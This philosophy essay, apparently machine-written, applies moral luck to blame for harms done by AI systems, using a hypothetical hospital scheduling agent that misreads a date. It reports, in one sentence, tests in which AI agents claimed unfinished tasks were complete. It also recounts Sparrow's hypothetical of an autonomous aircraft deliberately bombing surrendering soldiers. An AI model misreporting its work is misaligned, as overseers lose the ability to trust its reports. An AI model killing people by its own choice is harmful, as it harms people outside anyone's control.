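# Moral Luck and Blame for What AI Systems Do

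## What moral luck is and why it matters for AI

Moral luck occurs when a person correctly receives praise or blame for something that depended largely on factors outside their control. Philosophers have argued about it under that name since 1976, mostly using examples of drivers, would-be murderers and painters. The same problem arises for people who build and use AI systems, since they decide how much care to take before anyone knows what the systems will do.

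Two hypothetical firms, Alder and Birch, each build a scheduling agent for hospitals, an AI system that reads referrals, books appointments and follows up with patients on its own. The firms design their agents in the same way, run the same tests and release them with the same safeguards. Alder's customer is a hospital whose older records hold dates in an unusual format. Alder's agent misreads one of these dates, and a patient who needed an urgent check misses the appointment and dies. Birch's customer has no such records, and no patient there is harmed. If the firms had swapped customers, the death would have followed Birch's release instead.

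Similar products are already on sale. Kayser (2026), in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, reported that a service from Amazon's cloud business can now handle patients' incoming phone calls on its own, even outside business hours. It is also not unusual for one system to work with two sets of records. Gaikwad (2026), in *Two health systems, two EHRs, one AI platform for patient access*, described two health systems that keep their records in different software but use the same AI platform.

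A death of roughly this kind has happened, though without AI. In 2022 a patient of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) in Columbus, Ohio, missed a mental health appointment. The new records software marked the patient as absent but did not add the appointment to the queue that prompts staff to rebook, and staff never made the three phone calls on separate days that VA rules required. The patient died some weeks later. In the VA Office of Inspector General's *Scheduling Error of the New Electronic Health Record* (2024), inspectors concluded that the lack of contact "may have contributed" to the patient's relapse and death. They also faulted how a nurse practitioner and a psychologist had assessed the patient. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Scheduling Challenges Within the New Electronic Health Record May Affect Future Sites* (2024), five VA medical centres were using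 the same scheduling software, and VA had known of significant limitations in it, though not necessarily of this one. The invented case is simpler because Alder and Birch differ only in luck. In the real case, nobody can be sure that the software error caused the death, and several people fell short in ways that had nothing to do with luck.

### The term and the four kinds of luck

The modern debate began with a pair of papers, both titled *Moral Luck* (Williams and Nagel, 1976). Bernard Williams coined the phrase and expected it to sound like a contradiction. Immanuel Kant had held that a good will keeps its whole worth even if it achieves nothing, and many people think a judgement must be immune from luck to count as moral. Williams wrote about a painter, modelled on Gauguin, who leaves his family for his art. How the painter later feels about that choice will depend on how his talent develops.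 Thomas Nagel's paper was a reply, which he later revised. Lang (2018), in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, credits Adam Smith with anticipating the worry about moral luck in 1759.

The revised version of Nagel's *Moral Luck* (1979) uses the term wherever a significant part of what someone does depends on factors beyond his control and people still judge him for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) has a stricter definition, which also requires the judgement to be correct. If most people blame Alder more than Birch, that is moral luck in Nagel's sense, but it is moral luck in the stricter sense only if those people are right. The stricter sense is more useful here because under it a survey of opinion cannot settle what anyone deserves.

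Nagel distinguished four kinds of luck. The kind that separates Alder from Birch is resultant luck, which is luck in how an action turns out. Nagel's example is a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked and kills a child only because the child happens to run into the road.

Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations and choices a person faces. In Nagel's example, a concentration camp officer might have led a quiet life if the Nazis had never come to power, and a man leading a quiet life in Argentina might have become such an officer if he had not left Germany on business in 1930. The same kind of luck could separate two engineering managers at an AI company, each of whom would give in if a customer demanded release before the tests were finished. One gets that demand and gives in, while the other keeps a clean record because no customer ever makes it.

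People also do not choose their temperament, inclinations or abilities, and luck in these is called constitutive luck. Nagel observed that someone may be envious by nature and behave impeccably, and others will still think less of him for the envy. An AI agent looks like an extreme case, since its dispositions come from its training and design. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of live agents in which some reported a task as complete when it was not. A scheduling agent with that habit would have had no say in acquiring it. Whether such an agent is a proper object of moral judgement at all is a separate question.

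Causal luck is luck in how earlier circumstances determine what one does. Alder's agent misread the date because of its trained parameters, the record it received and any random choices its software made, and it controlled none of these. But engineers' decisions have causes too. Causal luck is essentially the problem of free will, and it led Nagel to say that the area of genuine agency seems to shrink "to an extensionless point" once one subtracts everything affected by luck. Some philosophers drop the category because they think circumstantial and constitutive luck together already cover it.

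### The control principle and the difference intuition

The control principle is the claim that people are blameworthy only for what was under their control. It follows that if two people differ only in ways that neither controlled, nobody should judge one more harshly than the other. Everyday excuses support the principle. For example, when a woman steps on a man's toes, he stops blaming her once he learns that somebody pushed her.

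The difference intuition conflicts with this. It is the sense that if two people are equally careless, the one who causes harm is more to blame. Kneer and Machery name the intuition in *No luck for moral luck* and illustrate it with two drinkers. Sally and John drink the same amount at a bar, and both drive home. A child stumbles in front of Sally's car and dies, while John arrives without incident. Philosophers have generally supposed that people will think Sally is more blameworthy, and psychologists have since tested this.

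Carelessness is essential to the intuition. A driver wholly without fault who kills a child will feel terrible, Nagel wrote, but he has nothing to reproach himself with, and so his case is "not yet" one of moral bad luck. The driver with unchecked brakes is in a different position. He will blame himself for the death, whereas if no child had appeared he would have blamed himself only slightly, for the brakes. Nagel suggested that in cases of negligence blame seems to follow the product of two things, the degree of fault and the seriousness of the outcome. With no fault the product is zero, however bad the outcome. (Taken literally, it would also be zero for a careless driver who hits nobody, which Nagel did not believe, so this is a rough pattern and not a formula.)

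"The same care" can therefore describe two quite different stories about Alder and Birch:

- In the careful version, both firms tested every date format that a competent developer would have thought of, and the one that defeated Alder's agent was a real oddity.
- In the careless version, both firms knew that hospitals keep old records in odd formats, and both skipped the relevant test to save a week.

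Few people would blame Alder more than Birch in the careful version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar pair of drivers who have taken every precaution, one of whom kills a dog that runs into the road, and there too people are reluctant to blame one driver more than the other. In the careless version, both firms are at fault because each could have run the test and did not. They otherwise differ only in which hospital's records their agents came across and in what followed, and neither firm controlled that. The control principle therefore implies that they are equally to blame, but the difference intuition is that Alder is more to blame. These cannot both be right, so anyone drawn to both has to give up the intuition, weaken the principle, or find a hidden difference between the firms.

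### Two layers of luck

In Sally's case, luck affects whether her driving kills the child. A developer is one step further from the outcome because an AI system acts in between. The developer may not control what the system does in a given case, and the consequences may be outside the control of both.

A change to the story separates the layers. Suppose that Birch's hospital also had the odd dates, and that Birch's agent dropped an appointment exactly as Alder's did, but the patient called to ask about it and a doctor saw her the same day. The two agents have now done the same thing, and the firms differ only in what happened next. In the original story, the agents behaved differently although their makers had not. Someone who says that Alder was unlucky might mean that it was unlucky in how its agent behaved or in what happened afterward.

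Some made-up numbers help. Say that one hospital in 50 keeps dates in the odd format, that the agent drops an urgent appointment at one in 10 of those hospitals, and that one such lapse in 100 ends in a death. For each hospital it supplied, either firm then ran a risk of

1/50 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/50,000.

On the day of release, the risk was identical for Alder and Birch, but some parts of it were less fixed than others. More testing by the developer would have lowered the one-in-10 chance, and a hospital could have lowered the one-in-100 chance by having staff phone every patient who did not show up. Whether something was "outside control" is partly a matter of degree, and it depends on whose control is meant.

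Whether an event counts as luck also depends on whose act is being judged. The misread date is a result of what Alder did, but it is the agent's own act, if anyone wants to judge the agent. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers 2023) proposes a deliberately modest sense of control for current systems, in which a system controls an action if the action results from the correct operation of its program. In that sense, Alder's agent may well have controlled the booking error, provided its program was running correctly. The error would then count as luck for the firm and as conduct for the agent. The patient's death remains luck for both. This sense of control does not require that the agent had any choice about its program, so the agent is still subject to constitutive luck.

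The hospital is also subject to luck. Checking every booking would defeat the purpose of having an agent, so the hospital sets rules in advance. Baum and colleagues argue that this moves the luck around without removing it. It now matters whether the rules happen to cover what comes up, rather than whether the agent happened to act well on a particular morning. One hospital tells its agent to pass any unreadable date to a clerk, perhaps because a clerk mentioned the old files the week before. An equally conscientious hospital never writes that rule because nobody there hears of the old files.

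### Objects, parties and kinds of responsibility

Two people who disagree about whether Alder "is responsible" may be talking about different things. One may be judging the firm's intention, for example, and the other its process or the result. A firm's intention is what it was trying to bring about, and both firms wanted patients to be seen. Its process is what it did before anyone knew the result: design, testing, precautions, monitoring and the decision to release. The result is what then happened. In the careless version, the two firms have the same decent intentions and the same poor process but different results. Someone who judges only the process will fault them equally. Blaming Alder more, when everything else is known to be equal, requires giving weight to the result itself.

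They may also be judging different parties. The developer builds and trains the system, the deployer (here the hospital) uses it in a particular setting, and some people will want to judge the system as well. Baum and colleagues hold that a developer must supply a system that people can oversee, and that a deployer must assign somebody competent to oversee it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* leaves open how long developers remain accountable for the untoward consequences of their products, and a hospital may keep a scheduling agent for years after the developer last tested it.

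Responsibility can mean blameworthiness, answerability or liability. Blameworthiness is being a fitting target of blame, resentment or indignation. Answerability is being open to a justified demand to explain and justify what happened, whether or not one was at fault. According to Baum and colleagues, a party that must answer for a harm can offer a justification, which denies that the conduct was wrong, or an excuse, which admits the wrong but gives a reason why blame would be unfair. Blame is appropriate only if both fail. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, and a party that must explain a harm does not automatically owe money for it.

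All of these came up in the Columbus case. Hospital leaders answered for what happened by telling a member of the patient's family that a scheduling error had contributed to a missed opportunity for an appointment, and by apologising. The VA Office of Inspector General found shortcomings in the work of particular clinicians, which could be grounds for blame, but it stated that its findings did not establish legal liability.

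In the careful version of the two-firms example, it is much harder to know whom to blame. Alder tested well, the hospital followed its rules, and nobody foresaw the odd date, but a patient died. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, asks who, if anyone, is morally responsible in cases like this. A responsibility gap is a harm that an autonomous system causes and for which no one seems to be properly responsible. In the standard case, nobody was at fault or foresaw the harm, so no one is responsible on any account that ties responsibility to control or to a person's own judgement.

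## Arguments over whether results change what a person deserves

In the careless version of the two-firms example, Alder and Birch skipped the same test, and a patient died after Alder's release but not after Birch's. The most popular view among philosophers is that the firms are equally to blame. Hartman reports this in *Moral Luck and the Unfairness of Morality*, based on his catalogue of published opinions, although he belongs to the minority who would blame Alder more. A few philosophers think nobody deserves blame for anything. Most of the arguments concern individual people, so it helps to think of each firm as one person who decided to skip the test.

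### The argument from control

The argument for equal blame takes only a few lines:

1. Two people can deserve different degrees of blame only if they differ in something that was under their control.
2. Alder and Birch differ only in which records their agents came across and in what happened next, and neither firm controlled that.
3. Therefore, Alder and Birch deserve the same degree of blame.

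The claim about Alder and Birch is true by stipulation, so the argument depends on the general claim about control. Enoch and Marmor, in *The Case Against Moral Luck*, do not try to prove that general claim. They think it is so intuitive that nobody should give it up without very strong reasons, and they argue that defenders of moral luck have not supplied any. In their main example, Arnold and Brian both drive home drunk from a party and go through a red light. Arnold gets home without incident, but Brian hits and kills a pedestrian.

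Brian and Arnold both drove drunk, but only Brian killed a pedestrian. Enoch and Marmor distinguish two meanings of the natural claim that Brian did something worse. It could mean that a drunken drive that ends in a death is a worse event than one that does not. That is true, but it does not show that Brian is more to blame, since an earthquake that kills thousands is also worse than one that kills a few, and nobody is to blame for either. The claim could also mean that Brian is responsible for a killing and Arnold is not. But people are not morally responsible for their actions under every true description. If the pedestrian had been about to invent a cure for AIDS, Brian would have prevented the cure, yet few people would hold him responsible for millions of deaths.

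The AIDS example is weaker than it looks because someone who thinks results matter can limit the claim to foreseeable results. Brian could not have foreseen the loss of a cure, but a pedestrian's death is the kind of result that makes drunk driving wrong. Enoch and Marmor argue more convincingly that foreseeability does not distinguish the two men either, since each could foresee before he set off that he might kill somebody.

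As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the legal philosopher Michael Moore's argument, people resent those who cause harm more than those who only risk it, and they feel guiltier when they cause harm themselves. Moore thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. Enoch and Marmor explain these reactions differently, by distinguishing blameworthiness from what they call blame-related reactions, such as punishment, public condemnation and remorse. How severely to punish someone depends partly on deterrence, dangerousness and cost, so two equally blameworthy people may merit different punishments. David Lewis examined whether punishment may leave something to chance. Who should bear a financial loss also depends on more than blame. An investor who makes a sound decision and loses everything has done nothing blameworthy, but she isn't entitled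 to her money back. Likewise, Alder could owe the patient's family compensation while Birch owes nothing, even if the firms are equally to blame.

This reply works well for punishment and compensation but less well for resentment. On one account, to be blameworthy is simply to be a fitting target of reactions like resentment. Enoch and Marmor object that resentment is fitting only when the person is already blameworthy. They add that anyone who holds the account must pick out a few core reactions that define blameworthiness, and that punishment would not be among them. Resentment presumably would be, though. Michael Otsuka argues that if two drivers are equally reckless and one runs over a dog, its owner can reasonably feel more resentment than the owner of a dog that escapes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that the extra resentment may be understandable without being justified,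 which leaves both sides relying on their intuitions.

Nagel expected some people to dismiss these judgements as passing feelings. He imagined a parent who has carelessly left a baby in the bath with the water running. Rushing upstairs, the parent already knows that he has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if it has not. Nagel concluded that this is a genuine moral judgement because the parent can make it before learning the result. Rosebury (1995), in *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"*, doubts that the lucky parent has "merely" been careless. The parent's slip might have led to something awful, and even remembering it can bring on a cold sweat. Rosebury describes a drowning as "negligence multiplied by disaster", in which horror and self-reproach intensify each other. Nagel's example also proves less than he thought, because people can predict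 their own biases as well as their considered judgements.

In a later paper, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Enoch compares moral judgement with judgements of rationality. Whether a basketball coach chose the right player to take the last shot in a tied game depends on the probabilities as she knew them, not on whether the ball went in. Enoch thinks people have reason to care about the moral equivalent because how well someone acts in the circumstances she faces predicts her future conduct better than one result does. Nagel thought that large gambles are different. If the Decembrists had overthrown the tsar in 1825, they would be heroes, but they failed and bore some responsibility for the terrible punishment of the troops who followed them. But he conceded that it seems rational to leave whatever happened after the choice out of the judgement.

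### Being to blame for more things without being more to blame

Holding Alder and Birch equally to blame may seem to imply that Alder is not to blame for the death, which is hard to believe. Michael Zimmerman avoids this by distinguishing what a person is responsible for (scope) from how responsible or blameworthy the person is (degree). On his view, as Hartman sets it out, luck can change the scope of responsibility but not its degree. Alder is responsible for a skipped test and a death, and Birch only for a skipped test, but they are equally blameworthy.

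One objection to equal blame is that wrongs normally add up. Somebody who has committed two burglaries is usually more to blame than somebody who has committed one, so the death should likewise add to Alder's blame. Zimmerman can answer that a second burglary involves a second choice, while the death involved no choice by Alder beyond the one that Birch also made. That is a good answer for anyone who already accepts the control principle, but it shows everyone else only that equal blame is a coherent view.

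Matt Talbert reached a similar conclusion in 2024 without starting from control. His argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, uses a pair of cases from Sara Bernstein. In both, two assassins shoot the same victim. In one case either bullet would have been enough to kill him, and in the other it took both. Theories of causation disagree about whether each assassin contributes more to the death in the first case or the second. Talbert points out that nobody would change their mind about how blameworthy the assassins are after switching theories of causation. He infers that the size of a person's causal contribution does not affect the degree of blame. A result could affect the degree of blame only through the person's causal connection to it, so the result does not affect it either.

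Talbert's argument is useful when a harm has several causes that are hard to separate. Alder's agent misread a date, a hospital relied on the agent, and an illness went untreated. If Talbert is right, investigators could decide how blameworthy Alder is before they settle how much it contributed to the death. They would still need to know what Alder caused to say what it is to blame for.

### Results as evidence of carelessness

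Outside philosophers' examples, people rarely know that two firms took equal care. Norvin Richards, Judith Jarvis Thomson and Rosebury, among others, have used this fact to explain the difference intuition. Outsiders usually cannot see how careful someone was, but careless people cause harm more often than careful people do. A harmful result is therefore a reason to think that the person was careless, and so to blame them more. On this evidential account, the result changes what others have reason to believe about the person but not what the person deserves.

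Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose that 20% of developers are careless, that a careless developer's release has a 5% chance of causing serious harm, and that a careful developer's release has a 1% chance. Among 1,000 developers who each release one system, the expected numbers are:

| | Harm | No harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Careful | 8 | 792 | 800 |
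| All developers | 18 | 982 | 1,000 |

Of the 18 developers whose systems cause harm, 10 were careless. Of the 982 whose systems do not, 190 were careless. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answers:

P(careless | harm) = (0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.01) = 0.010 / 0.018 ≈ 56%

P(careless | no harm) = (0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.99) = 0.190 / 0.982 ≈ 19%

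An observer who knows nothing else and blames developers in proportion to the probability that they were careless will blame a developer almost three times as much after a harmful release as after a harmless one. That looks like the difference intuition, but this observer uses results only as evidence of carelessness. The observer will also often blame careful developers, who make up 44% of those whose systems cause harm.

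A good result is much weaker evidence of care than a bad result is of carelessness. One harmless release lowers the probability that a developer is careless only from 20% to 19%, because 95% of careless developers' releases are also harmless. If a developer's habits stay the same and its releases are independent, it takes about 20 harmless releases in a row to bring the probability below 10%.

A bad result is stronger evidence of carelessness when care would have reduced the risk more. If careless releases caused harm 1.2% of the time instead of 5%, a harm would raise the probability of carelessness only to 23%. In the careful version of the two-firms example, the harm is similarly weak evidence, because competent testing would probably have missed the date format anyway.

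Results also matter less as more is known about the process. If inspectors are already 99% sure that Alder skipped the test, the death raises that figure to 99.8%, and it would have stayed at 99.0% if nobody had died. If Alder's own record of the decision has made them certain, the death doesn't change their estimate. Independent evidence can even contradict what the results suggest. Enoch and Marmor note that there might be good reason to believe that Arnold, who hit nobody, was the more reckless driver.

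The evidential account implies that people should blame Alder and Birch equally once they accept that both firms skipped the same test. If they still blame Alder more, either they have not really accepted this or the account is incomplete. Psychologists' surveys can help determine which, though an intuition that comes partly from bias might still be correct.

Rosebury thinks moral judgement should be about an act at the time of acting, given what the person knew and what they should have taken the trouble to find out. A result can be evidence of fault in that act. A developer who sincerely wants patients to be safe but never looks at how hospitals store their dates is still at fault for not looking. The more serious the possible harm, the more a person must inquire before acting. Later evidence that reasonable inquiry would not have found does not count against the developer.

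### Nagel's regress from results to circumstances and character

The arguments so far treat the decision to skip the test as something the firms controlled. But a manager may have made that decision because a customer set a tight deadline, and because she is the sort of person who gives in under pressure. She chose neither the customer's deadline nor, for the most part, her temperament. Nagel thought that whoever sets results aside for lack of control will have to set these things aside as well:

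1. If people are not to blame for results because they do not control them, they are not to blame for anything else they do not control.
2. People do not control the situations they face, the temperament they bring to them or the earlier causes of both.
3. What people decide is a product of these things.
4. Therefore, people are not to blame for their decisions either.

Judging people by their inner acts instead of their outward ones does not eliminate luck. Nagel cites Joel Feinberg's remark that a coughing fit can interfere with a decision as surely as with the path of a bullet.

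Nagel considered and rejected the view that this seemingly absurd consequence refutes the control principle. He thought the principle was more than a generalisation from a few easy cases, because whenever someone notices a new way in which control is missing, its absence seems to matter there too. He compared the problem to scepticism about knowledge, where ordinary standards for checking a belief seem to undermine every belief when applied consistently. He could not give up the principle or accept its consequence, and he concluded that in a sense the problem has no solution.

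Many philosophers reject the regress because they think a person can control her decision without controlling its causes. Compatibilists, who hold that people can be responsible even if earlier events determine everything they do, take control to be something like the ability to recognise good reasons and act on them. A manager who understood the risk and could have held back the release had that ability, wherever her temperament came from. Enoch and Marmor also argue that people have more control over pulling a trigger than over whether the bullet hits. They admit that the line between the two is rough, and that if nobody can defend any such line, their case against moral luck fails. They think morality would collapse with it.

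Zimmerman instead extends his view to circumstances and character. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, George shoots Henry for insulting him. Georg does not shoot Henrik, but only because he is timid, thick-skinned, or too deaf to hear the insults. If Georg would freely have fired but for a trait like these that was outside his control, Zimmerman considers him exactly as blameworthy as George. On this view, the scope of Georg's responsibility is zero because there is nothing in particular he is to blame for, but he is still blameworthy.

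This view is consistent but hard to accept. In *Accepting Moral Luck*, Hartman imagines Charles, who enjoys gambling but has never been reckless. If Charles lost his job, he would be so distraught that he would freely gamble away his family's savings, but he never loses the job. An angel tells his wife, Jan, what he would have done, and she blames him for it. Hartman argues that her blame would make no sense to Charles, who has done nothing, plans nothing and thinks gambling away one's savings is wrong. If someone as well placed as Jan cannot blame him intelligibly, that is some evidence that he is not blameworthy.

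Zimmerman could reply that a person can be blameworthy even when blaming him would be pointless, and Hartman grants the distinction. But the example does show a drawback of Zimmerman's view, which would make nearly everyone blameworthy for an enormous number of things they never did. Even then, some luck would remain, because Zimmerman concedes that a person may have some traits essentially. If Georg could not lack a trait and still be Georg, it makes no sense to ask what he would have done without it.

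### Hartman's case for luck in results

Moore reverses Nagel's regress. He argues that luck in circumstances or character does affect blame, and that all kinds of luck are equally relevant or irrelevant, so luck in results affects blame too. Hartman accepts the conclusion but thinks Moore's claim that "luck is luck" merely restates what is in dispute. He argues instead by analogy, using three assassins with the same intention and plan.

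Hartman compares three women who each intend to shoot someone dead. Sneezy has a sneezing fit and cannot pull the trigger, Off-Target fires but a bird gets in the way of the bullet, and Bullseye fires and kills her victim. Hartman assumes that Off-Target is more to blame than Sneezy because she tried to kill someone, even though only an allergy separates them. He then argues that Bullseye and Off-Target differ in a similar way. In both pairs, luck is the main difference, the women's states of mind are nearly the same, and the extra event (the shot in the first pair, the death in the second) depends on a woman's voluntary choice. He concludes that Bullseye is probably more to blame than Off-Target.

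Hartman's opponents can point out that Off-Target and Bullseye performed the same free action, while Sneezy did not. If blame depends only on free actions, that difference is enough to distinguish the pairs. Hartman replies that this assumes what is in dispute. The reply is fair, but his own assumption about Sneezy can also be disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dana Nelkin objects that one can accept luck in circumstances in general and still think that Sneezy and Off-Target are equally to blame, since Sneezy had done everything except pull the trigger. Nagel's example of the man who moved to Argentina and never became a Nazi officer makes it easier to believe that circumstances matter. But that man formed no murderous plan, so his case is much less like that of Off-Target and Bullseye, and an analogy based on it is weaker.

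Hartman's answer to the charge of unfairness is stronger. Many people feel that it would be unfair to blame Alder more than Birch for something neither controlled. In an example adapted from Hartman, one woman drives home drunk from a party and hits nobody. A second would do the same, but her car will not start. A third would too, but she has to work that night and misses the party. A fourth will never drive drunk, but only because a drunk driver killed her father when she was a child. Most of those who reject luck in results still think that the woman who drives is more to blame than the other three. Yet luck separates her from them just as it separates her from a drunk driver who kills someone. If unfairness rules out blaming her less than that driver, it should also rule out blaming her more than the other three women.

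Perhaps, then, morality has to meet only a more modest standard of fairness. Hartman suggests that a person is to blame for an event only if it depended at least partly on her free action or omission, and for a wrong action only if she had a fair opportunity to avoid it. The death after Alder's release meets both requirements in substance, since it depended on skipping a test that Alder could have run, and harm to patients was a foreseeable result of skipping it. Hartman adds that luck in results is in one way fairer than the other kinds. Nobody chooses the era or family she is born into, but Alder could have avoided this risk by spending another week on testing. Otsuka similarly says that a person who freely takes a wrongful risk may become more blameworthy if it turns out badly.

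Meeting these requirements only means that blame is not ruled out. The requirements explain how Alder can be to blame for the death, but they do not show that the death makes Alder more blameworthy overall. Zimmerman could accept both requirements and hold that the death affects only the scope of Alder's blame. Hartman has answered one objection to luck in results, but the positive case for it still depends largely on the example of the three assassins.

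### Defences of a line at results

Someone who accepts luck in circumstances and character but not in results needs a reason for the distinction other than a general appeal to fairness. Eduardo Rivera-López proposes that the reason is necessity. If people refused to blame anyone whose circumstances were a matter of luck, they could never blame anyone, so they have to accept that kind of luck. They can hold people responsible without counting results, so they need not accept luck in results. Hartman would ask why luck should be acceptable only where blame would be impossible without it. That question is reasonable, but it is also reasonable to keep exceptions to the control principle as few as possible.

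Philip Swenson tries to show that luck in circumstances is not unfair after all. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, Alice comes across a drowning child and saves him, while Claire walks along the same river and meets nobody. Alice seems to have had an unfair chance to earn praise. But suppose she was 90% likely to attempt and complete the rescue, and that she would deserve 10 units of praise for doing so and 90 units of blame for failing to. Before she acted, her expected desert was

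0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0,

and Claire's was also zero. The easier it is to do the right thing, the less praise one earns by doing it and the more blame by not doing it. The calculation works only if praise and blame match the probabilities exactly, and Hartman doubts that they come in such fine gradations. He also points out that Alice did not choose to face the test.

Another defence holds that a person is to blame for what her conduct expresses about her, such as indifference to patients' safety, and does not appeal to fairness. Hartman acknowledges that views of this kind imply that luck in results is the only kind of luck irrelevant to blame. Skipping the test expressed the same attitude at both firms, while a manager who never faced a deadline never expressed it. On such a view, the reason for disregarding luck in results but not in circumstances comes from what blame is about, so the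 charge of instability has much less force. The line between conduct and results is still unclear in places, since a bodily movement, or even the final moment of forming an intention, might count as part of the conduct or as its first result.

Susan Wolf takes a position between the two camps. She agrees that two equally reckless people are equally blameworthy, but she thinks something is wrong with a person who kills someone and feels no worse than if he had been lucky. Such a person lacks what Williams calls agent-regret, the special regret people feel over harm they have caused. Wolf describes a "nameless virtue" of taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions, even beyond what one is strictly to blame for, and compares it to generosity, which also goes beyond what justice requires. On her view, Alder ought to apologise, help the family and accept burdens that Birch does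 not have to, although Alder is no more blameworthy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two objections to Wolf's view. Moore asks why anyone who grants that Alder ought to blame itself more should deny that it is more to blame. Wolf need not grant that Alder ought to blame itself more, because taking on an extra burden is not the same as judging oneself worse. Darren Domsky's objection is harder to answer. When people compare two reckless drivers, they think the one who killed somebody is more to blame, and do not merely hope he will feel worse. The virtue Wolf describes does not explain this judgment, so she needs something like the evidential account as well.

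### Doubts about blame altogether

Nagel left the problem as a paradox, but some philosophers accept the conclusion of his regress. Galen Strawson, whose view Hartman summarises, thinks true responsibility is impossible. He argues that to deserve blame for what they do, people would have to be responsible for being the kind of people who do it, and that would require having created themselves from nothing. Nobody has done that, so nobody deserves blame. Neil Levy and Bruce Waller also conclude that luck undermines responsibility.

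If they are right, there is no moral luck in the stricter sense, because nobody deserves any blame for luck to increase. Alder and Birch would be equal because neither deserves any. The patient's death would still be bad, and it would still make sense to stop firms from skipping tests.

Williams, by contrast, thought that a standard of fairness no possible being could meet was the wrong standard. Whether that is a good reply depends on whether one is more confident that some people deserve blame or that blame requires control over every cause of an act. The compatibilists' account of control gives a principled reason to prefer ordinary blame, but the sceptics think it describes something less than real responsibility. The sceptics' argument gives no special support to excusing Alder for the death while still blaming both firms for the skipped test.

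### What each position implies for Alder and Birch

A second pair of cases shows differences that are hard to see in the original pair. Suppose a customer presses Alder's manager to release the system early, and she skips the test. Nobody presses Birch's manager, who runs the test but would have skipped it under the same pressure. No patient is harmed in either case.

| Position | Both firms skip the test, and only Alder's release leads to a death | Only Alder's manager faces pressure and skips the test |
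|---|---|---|
| Enoch and Marmor | Equally to blame, though Alder may owe more | Equally to blame, but nobody can be sure what Birch's manager would have done |
| Zimmerman | Equally to blame, though Alder is to blame for more | Equally to blame, though Birch's manager is to blame for nothing in particular |
| Line at results | Equally to blame | Alder's manager is more to blame |
| Wolf | Equally to blame, though Alder should take more upon itself | Alder's manager is more to blame |
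| Hartman | Alder is more to blame | Alder's manager is more to blame |
| Sceptics | Neither deserves blame | Neither deserves blame |

The evidential account has no row in the table because it is compatible with several of the other accounts. It matters most when nobody outside the firms knows how they tested. Whichever row is correct, a regulator who has heard only about the death has good reason to suspect Alder more than Birch. The regulator still has almost no reason to think Birch was careful. After seeing both firms' test records, the regulator would have to agree with Hartman to keep blaming Alder more.

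In the careful version, even Hartman would not blame Alder for the death. On his view, luck can add to blame only if the person had a fair opportunity to avoid a foreseeable harm, and Alder had already done what could reasonably be expected. Zimmerman's view and that of Enoch and Marmor still leave room for blame here. Both imply that if either firm would have skipped its tests under customer pressure, it is blameworthy for that reason, whether or not a patient died.

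## Whether responsibility gaps come from luck in results

In the careful version of the two-firms example, a patient died even though Alder had tested its agent properly. Since 2004, some philosophers have worried that AI will make such cases common, because systems that learn do things their makers could not have predicted. How much of this worry is justified depends partly on whether people can be responsible for results that luck helped to produce. If they can't, responsibility gaps are everywhere and existed long before AI. If they can, there are fewer gaps than there seem to be.

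### Matthias's argument from control

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which begins with ordinary machines. When a machine works as its manual describes, people hold the operator responsible for what it does, and when it has a defect, they hold the manufacturer responsible. Someone who burns down his house with a candle has only himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is to blame. Matthias thinks responsibility here depends on control. A manual gives the operator control by telling her how the machine will behave, and a defect takes some of that control away.

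Learning machines do not fit this rule. One of Matthias's examples is an office tower lift that keeps adapting to traffic. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings while in use, so nobody could have predicted the delay. Such a system learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of how it works.

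The argument has five steps:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she had control over it, which requires that she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules of behaviour while people are using it.
3. Its maker and its operator therefore cannot predict or prevent some of the things it does.
4. So neither of them controls those things, and neither is responsible for the harm that follows.
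5. The machine cannot be responsible either, so nobody is.

Step 1 is the control principle, applied to what a person is responsible for. On a strict reading, a person is responsible for a harm only if she controls whether it happens. Sally, who drove home drunk and killed a child, did not control whether a child would stumble in front of her car. On this reading, she is therefore not responsible for the death, just as the manufacturer is not responsible for the delay.

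On a looser reading, a person is responsible for a harm if they could have foreseen harm of that kind and could have avoided the risk. Sally is then responsible for the death. A manufacturer that knew its lifts sometimes strand people, and did nothing about it, is also responsible, even if it could not have predicted who would be stranded or when. On this reading, step 4 does not follow from step 3. In a footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He calls this "a different point", but it is the main point if people deserve blame for the risks they take.

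Matthias also describes a loss for which nobody is to blame and which involves no learning machine. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars, and it falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay. In such cases, he says, society bears the cost collectively, for example through taxes or insurance. He fears that learning machines will make such cases much more common. This claim about frequency is easier to defend than the claim that learning machines make it impossible in principle for anyone to be responsible for harm.

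### Sparrow's argument about weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft that an AI system controls and that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. There is no malfunction. The system knows what the soldiers are doing and has a reason for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow asks who should stand trial for this war crime, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

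1. A war can be just only if someone can bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible for what an autonomous weapon chooses to do, just as parents are not responsible for what their children do after leaving their care.
3. The officer who sent the weapon is not responsible either, because she had no control over its choice.
4. The weapon is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
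5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

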